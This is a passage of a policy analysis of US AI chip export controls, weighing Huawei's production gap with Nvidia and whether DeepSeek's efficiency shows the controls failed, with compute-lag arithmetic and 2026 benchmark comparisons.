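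These figures may understate what Huawei could sell. Designers normally include spare circuits, so a flawed die can often still go into a slower product. SMIC has probably also improved with practice, though it is unclear by how much. In ChinaTalk's autumn 2025 interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire treated a 30 percent yield as generous and 10 percent as low but possible.

Many Ascend chips did not depend on SMIC's yield because TSMC made their dies in Taiwan, for buyers that concealed Huawei's involvement. Government sources told CSIS that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million dies this way, enough for about 750,000 finished 910Cs after the same assembly losses. At Allen's rate, SMIC would have needed 125,000 wafers to make 2 million good dies.

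The US Commerce Department estimated Huawei's 2025 capacity at 200,000 AI chips, and a Bloomberg report implied about 300,000. The Taiwanese stockpile could have supplied either number, so Huawei's sales in that period are poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do or what the controls provoked them to do. They are better evidence of weak enforcement. The November 2026 rule tightens the checks that foreign chip factories must make on such customers.

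Memory also limits how many chips Huawei can make. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Each carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so Huawei would need 4.8 million stacks. It could at first use HBM bought before the American ban of December 2024. Once that runs out, it needs smugglers or Chinese suppliers, which started far behind the foreign leaders.

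Even SMIC relies on many foreign machines to make its dies. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban exporting ASML's immersion machines to China. These are the deep ultraviolet machines that SMIC uses for its finest patterns. McGuire expects the bill to pass by the end of 2026. Machines already in China would keep running, but SMIC would find it much harder to expand.

### How far behind Huawei is

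McGuire argues that the gap remains large. He calculates total compute by multiplying the quality of the chips by their quantity. He also assumes that Huawei can link its chips without losing any performance, an assumption that favours Huawei.

Huawei's 910C is slightly worse on paper than Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. By autumn 2025, Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as the H100. Huawei's published plans included no chip better than the 910C until late 2027, and at least one of its 2026 chips would be weaker than the 910C. Nvidia planned a chip for 2027 that would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's best chip that year.

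The table combines McGuire's figures with Huawei's reported output. It assumes that Nvidia's production grows by 25 percent a year and that Huawei's doubles again in 2027.

| Year | Huawei AI chips | Nvidia AI chips | Nvidia's advantage per chip | Nvidia's lead in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 300,000 | 5 million | 5 to 6 times | about 90 times |
| 2026 (projected) | 600,000 | 6.25 million | 10 times | about 100 times |
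| 2027 (projected) | 1.2 million | 7.8 million | 26 times | about 170 times |

Under these assumptions, Huawei falls further behind Nvidia even though it doubles its output every year. McGuire calculates that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027. Even with a 30 percent yield, making them would take 11 million wafers, nearly two-thirds of TSMC's annual output.

The ratios are too high because the calculation treats every Nvidia chip as one of the company's best. McGuire acknowledged that the lead in 2025 might have been between 10 and 100 times. He also served in the administration that wrote the controls, so he is not a neutral judge. But his argument would hold despite large errors. If Huawei made five times as many chips in 2027 as the table assumes, Nvidia would still produce more than 30 times as much compute.

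People who think the gap is closing can also cite figures. Some analysts said in 2025 that Huawei could already make millions of AI chips a year. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that February that his worries about chip supply had eased, and that a network of more than 2,000 companies was aiming for over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. Huawei also compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of its 910C chips for a theoretical 300 quadrillion or so 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the same period, which uses roughly a quarter of the electricity.

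CloudMatrix shows that Huawei can build a powerful system, but how many it can build depends on its chip supply. All 600,000 chips planned for 2026 would fill about 1,560 systems. Ren's target is harder to assess, since self-sufficiency could rise quickly in older chips and remain low in AI chips and memory. Nvidia's praise of Chinese rivals also deserves some suspicion. When Huang said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind", Washington was already willing to consider sales of chips only slightly better than China's own, so Nvidia had a reason to talk Huawei up.

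A better argument for a smaller gap is that Chinese companies use smuggled, rented and licensed Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's, while Nvidia's output serves the whole world. If they obtained the equivalent of 300,000 H100s from abroad in 2025, which the Megaspeed figures make plausible, they had at least twice the compute that Huawei supplied that year. In that case, the American lead in usable compute is much smaller than the lead in production, but still large.

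A lasting gap would mean that the extra Chinese effort Luck describes has so far done Washington little harm. It would also fit his preference for narrow controls agreed with allies, because the bottlenecks are in lithography machines and memory, which only a few allied countries supply. His warning about substitution would be more serious if the gap closed, provided the new chips were made in Chinese factories and didn't come from another hidden stockpile.

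Weak enforcement has probably reduced both effects Luck describes, the harm to Chinese AI and the pressure to replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones. A Chinese company that can smuggle or rent Nvidia chips has less need to buy from Huawei. If the November rule works, both the harm and the pressure should increase.

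## Does DeepSeek show that the controls failed?

DeepSeek's success is good evidence that the first chip rule was too weak, but poor evidence about the tighter rule that replaced it in October 2023. The company, whose cheap models alarmed investors in January 2025, reported using Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could still buy legally for most of 2023. By most measures, the best Chinese models were still four to nine months behind the best American ones in 2026, and DeepSeek's efficiency is only one possible reason the gap is so small.

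Luck does not seem to have commented publicly on DeepSeek. His argument in the CSIS essay is about Chinese substitutes for American technology, whereas DeepSeek became famous for getting more out of American chips.

### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of Nvidia's H100 with a slower link between chips. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of mid-2024.

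R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to reason through problems at length before replying. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, judged it roughly equal to OpenAI's o1 from the previous September. A week after the release, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day.

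The $5.576 million covers only the official training of V3, not R1, staff, or the earlier research and trial runs. In *DeepSeek*, his testimony to Congress, Allen cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, so the estimate could be well off. If it is right, the V3 run used about 4 percent of those chips for 55 days.

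The reported figure is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found that DeepSeek's methods could reach the reported efficiency on H800s, but could not confirm which chips the company had used. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained R1 on banned H100s, and the company would have good reason to hide their use.

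### How V3 saved compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. V3 contains 671 billion adjustable numbers but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Much of the model consists of small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a routing step picks eight of the 256 experts, as *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes. This "mixture of experts" design lets a model store a great deal of information without using all of it in every calculation.

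DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit ones that had been usual. The shorter numbers roughly double a chip's speed and take up half the memory. Rounding errors can build up over a long run, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

DeepSeek also cut the time that chips spend waiting for each other's results. It scheduled the work so that each chip calculated on one batch of data while the results from another batch were in transit. The company says this avoided almost all of the waiting.

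### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "scarcity fosters innovation". On this view, American companies could solve problems by buying more chips, while Chinese engineers had to find methods that needed fewer. The controls may therefore have sped up the progress they were meant to slow. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) made a milder version of the argument, accepting that the controls do limit Chinese compute.

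Scarcity probably influenced DeepSeek's design. Allen cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noted that many of V3's methods suit chips with slow links. But the scheduling method would have been useful without any controls, because it mainly hid delays between servers. Even in a cluster of unrestricted H100s, the links between servers are much slower than those between chips inside a server. Mixture-of-experts models and low-precision training were also established research topics before October 2022.

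DeepSeek's savings were also close to the existing trend. Allen's March 2025 report for CSIS cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, uses nearly the same rate and adds that chip performance per dollar doubles every two years. *LLMs4All* (2025) puts the training cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released 21 months before V3, at $50 million to $100 million. Together, the two trends would have cut that to between $4 million and $8 million by December 2024, and V3's $5.6 million is near the middle of that range. V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably ahead of the trend, but by much less than the headlines implied.

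High-Flyer's history may also explain DeepSeek's skill. Trading firms compete to act fractions of a second before their rivals, and High-Flyer had spent years making its data centres faster. By mid-2022, before the controls, it had more than 10,000 A100s. With that background, DeepSeek might have built an efficient model even without the controls.

Lin and Heim also point out that rivals with more chips can use the same methods. DeepSeek published the methods behind V3, and an American company that adopts them can use what it saves to build a better model. The American lead then stays about the same, which is what matters by Jake Sullivan's standard. The controls do less to serve their military aim, because a Chinese weapons laboratory can use the methods to do more with whatever chips it has.

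### Which rule does DeepSeek test?

DeepSeek is mostly a test of the October 2022 rule. According to Allen's sources, officials expected that rule to leave China with the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. They did not realise that Nvidia could turn finished A100s into legal A800s by blowing fuses to slow the link between chips. Former officials told Allen that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but BIS did not correct it until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion, although some of the chips were not for AI.

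Lin and Heim argue that if Washington had acted faster, DeepSeek might have had to train V3 on the much slower H20. They also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who called "the embargo on high-end chips" the company's main constraint. His comment makes it harder to believe that the controls helped him, though he could have learned from the shortage even if it was his main constraint.

This defence of the controls weakens with time. In January 2025, Sheehan and Winter-Levy could reasonably say that the tighter rule had only begun to matter, and that the gap might reopen as American companies installed newer chips. By late 2026 the rule was three years old, so its defenders now have to explain why Chinese models are still so close to American ones.

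### Why a large compute gap can mean a short lag

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose that a model's quality depends only on effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. One side has R times as much as the other, and both grow g-fold each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

lag in years = ln R / ln g

These calculations are the author's own illustration, not a published estimate. With R = 5 and g = 10, the lag is 0.70 years, or about eight months. If only the follower doubles its efficiency, R falls to 2.5 and the lag falls to about five months. If both sides adopt the new method, R stays at 5 and the lag does not change.

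| Leader's advantage (R) | Lag if effective compute grows 10-fold a year | Lag if it grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 5 months | 7 months |
| 5 times | 8 months | 12 months |
| 12 times | 13 months | 19 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 34 months |

A 100-fold advantage produces a lag only about three times as long as a fivefold one, because fast growth closes even a large gap quickly. Tenfold annual growth is a reasonable assumption, since Allen's CSIS report cites 4.6-fold annual growth in computing resources and threefold growth from algorithms, which multiply to 13.8-fold.

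Estimates of R differ greatly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects that the United States will have about six times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. Strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, combined with ending H200 licences, would raise that to 12 times. At tenfold growth, doubling the ratio would lengthen the lag only from about nine months to 13, but four months could matter a good deal if AI is improving quickly.

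The formula also suggests that Chinese developers do not depend on Huawei alone. McGuire calculates that Nvidia had a roughly 90-fold lead over Huawei in total compute in 2025. Under the formula, that lead would imply a lag of almost two years. The measured lag is much shorter, as one would expect if Chinese companies also use many Nvidia chips.

The formula can easily fail, though. National totals are a poor guide to how much compute one company can put into one model. If the two sides grow at different rates, R changes over time, and so does the lag. Data and engineering talent matter too, and a follower can copy some of what the leader has already discovered.

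### How far behind Chinese models were in 2026

The research institute Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and an American model has ranked first throughout.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading US models. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of only about two months. On CAISI's non-public test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a well-known public software test, the scores were 74 and 81 percent. Although CAISI is part of the US government, it chose its tests before it saw the results, so its estimate deserves more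 weight than DeepSeek's.

Other figures make the gap look almost closed. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the two countries' best models 2.7 percent apart. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for a gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent, also a record low. These figures clearly don't all use the same measure.

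Percentage scores can also understate the gap between two models when both are close to 100 percent. On a set of hard science questions, CAISI measured 96 percent for GPT-5.5 and 90 percent for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. V4 Pro therefore made two and a half times as many mistakes, although the scores differ by only six points.

Lags measured in months also depend on the method of comparison, because companies release models in steps. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one can compare a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend, and the answer can change a lot. For example, Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind closed ones since January 2026, with an average gap of eight points on its index. But it also finds that the leading score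 has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining eight points would take about seven months.

In the most recent report, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that Chinese models' lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months would still be within the range that Epoch has recorded since 2023.

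### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers and trains a new model to produce similar ones. The new model can gain much of the strong model's skill at a fraction of the original cost. Developers often do this with their own models, and DeepSeek used R1's answers to improve V3's reasoning.

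The dispute is about copying without permission. In his June 2026 testimony, Feith said Chinese companies were copying American models this way "at scale," but he didn't estimate how much it helped them. If it helped a great deal, the small gap wouldn't show that scarcity led to better methods or that the chip controls failed, because Chinese companies would be getting some of the benefit of American compute through the models' answers.

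V4 Pro's weaker results on unfamiliar tests fit this explanation, since a copied skill may not carry over well to new problems. But they fit other explanations equally well, such as that the developer prepared for popular tests. It will be easier to tell if American companies manage to block distillation, because the gap should then widen even if China's chip supply stays the same. Distillation alone cannot put a Chinese developer far ahead, because someone else has to build the stronger model first.

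### Training, serving and experiments

V3 is mainly evidence about training, where a shortage of chips probably hurts least. A company can set aside 2,048 chips for two months even if it has far fewer in total than its American rivals.

Serving users is different because every question adds work. DeepSeek has made this work more efficient too. While a model writes an answer, it keeps a working record of the text so far in the chip's memory, and DeepSeek's method compresses that record by up to 93 percent, so one chip can handle more users. But with equally efficient models, a country with a fifth of the compute can still serve only about a fifth as many users.

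Open-weight models get around part of this limit. An American company that adopts a Chinese one can run it on American chips, so the Chinese developer can win users abroad without supplying chips to serve them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a finding by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that Chinese open-weight models are drastically cheaper to use than leading American models. An American company's decision to adopt one is good evidence that the model is useful and cheap, but it isn't evidence of whether China has enough compute.

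The chip shortage may hurt experiments most. Researchers test many ideas at small scale before a large training run, and most fail. A company with fewer chips can test fewer ideas, and V3's published cost excludes this work. Feith notes that leaders at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. These companies have some reason to exaggerate when they want Washington or Beijing to let more chips through, but their large orders for Nvidia products suggest that the shortage is real.

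The number of experiments will matter more if AI systems take over AI research, a possibility central to the Rhodium Group's analysis. Extra compute would then support more automated researchers as well as larger models. The leader's methods could improve faster than the follower's, and an eight-month lag could grow.
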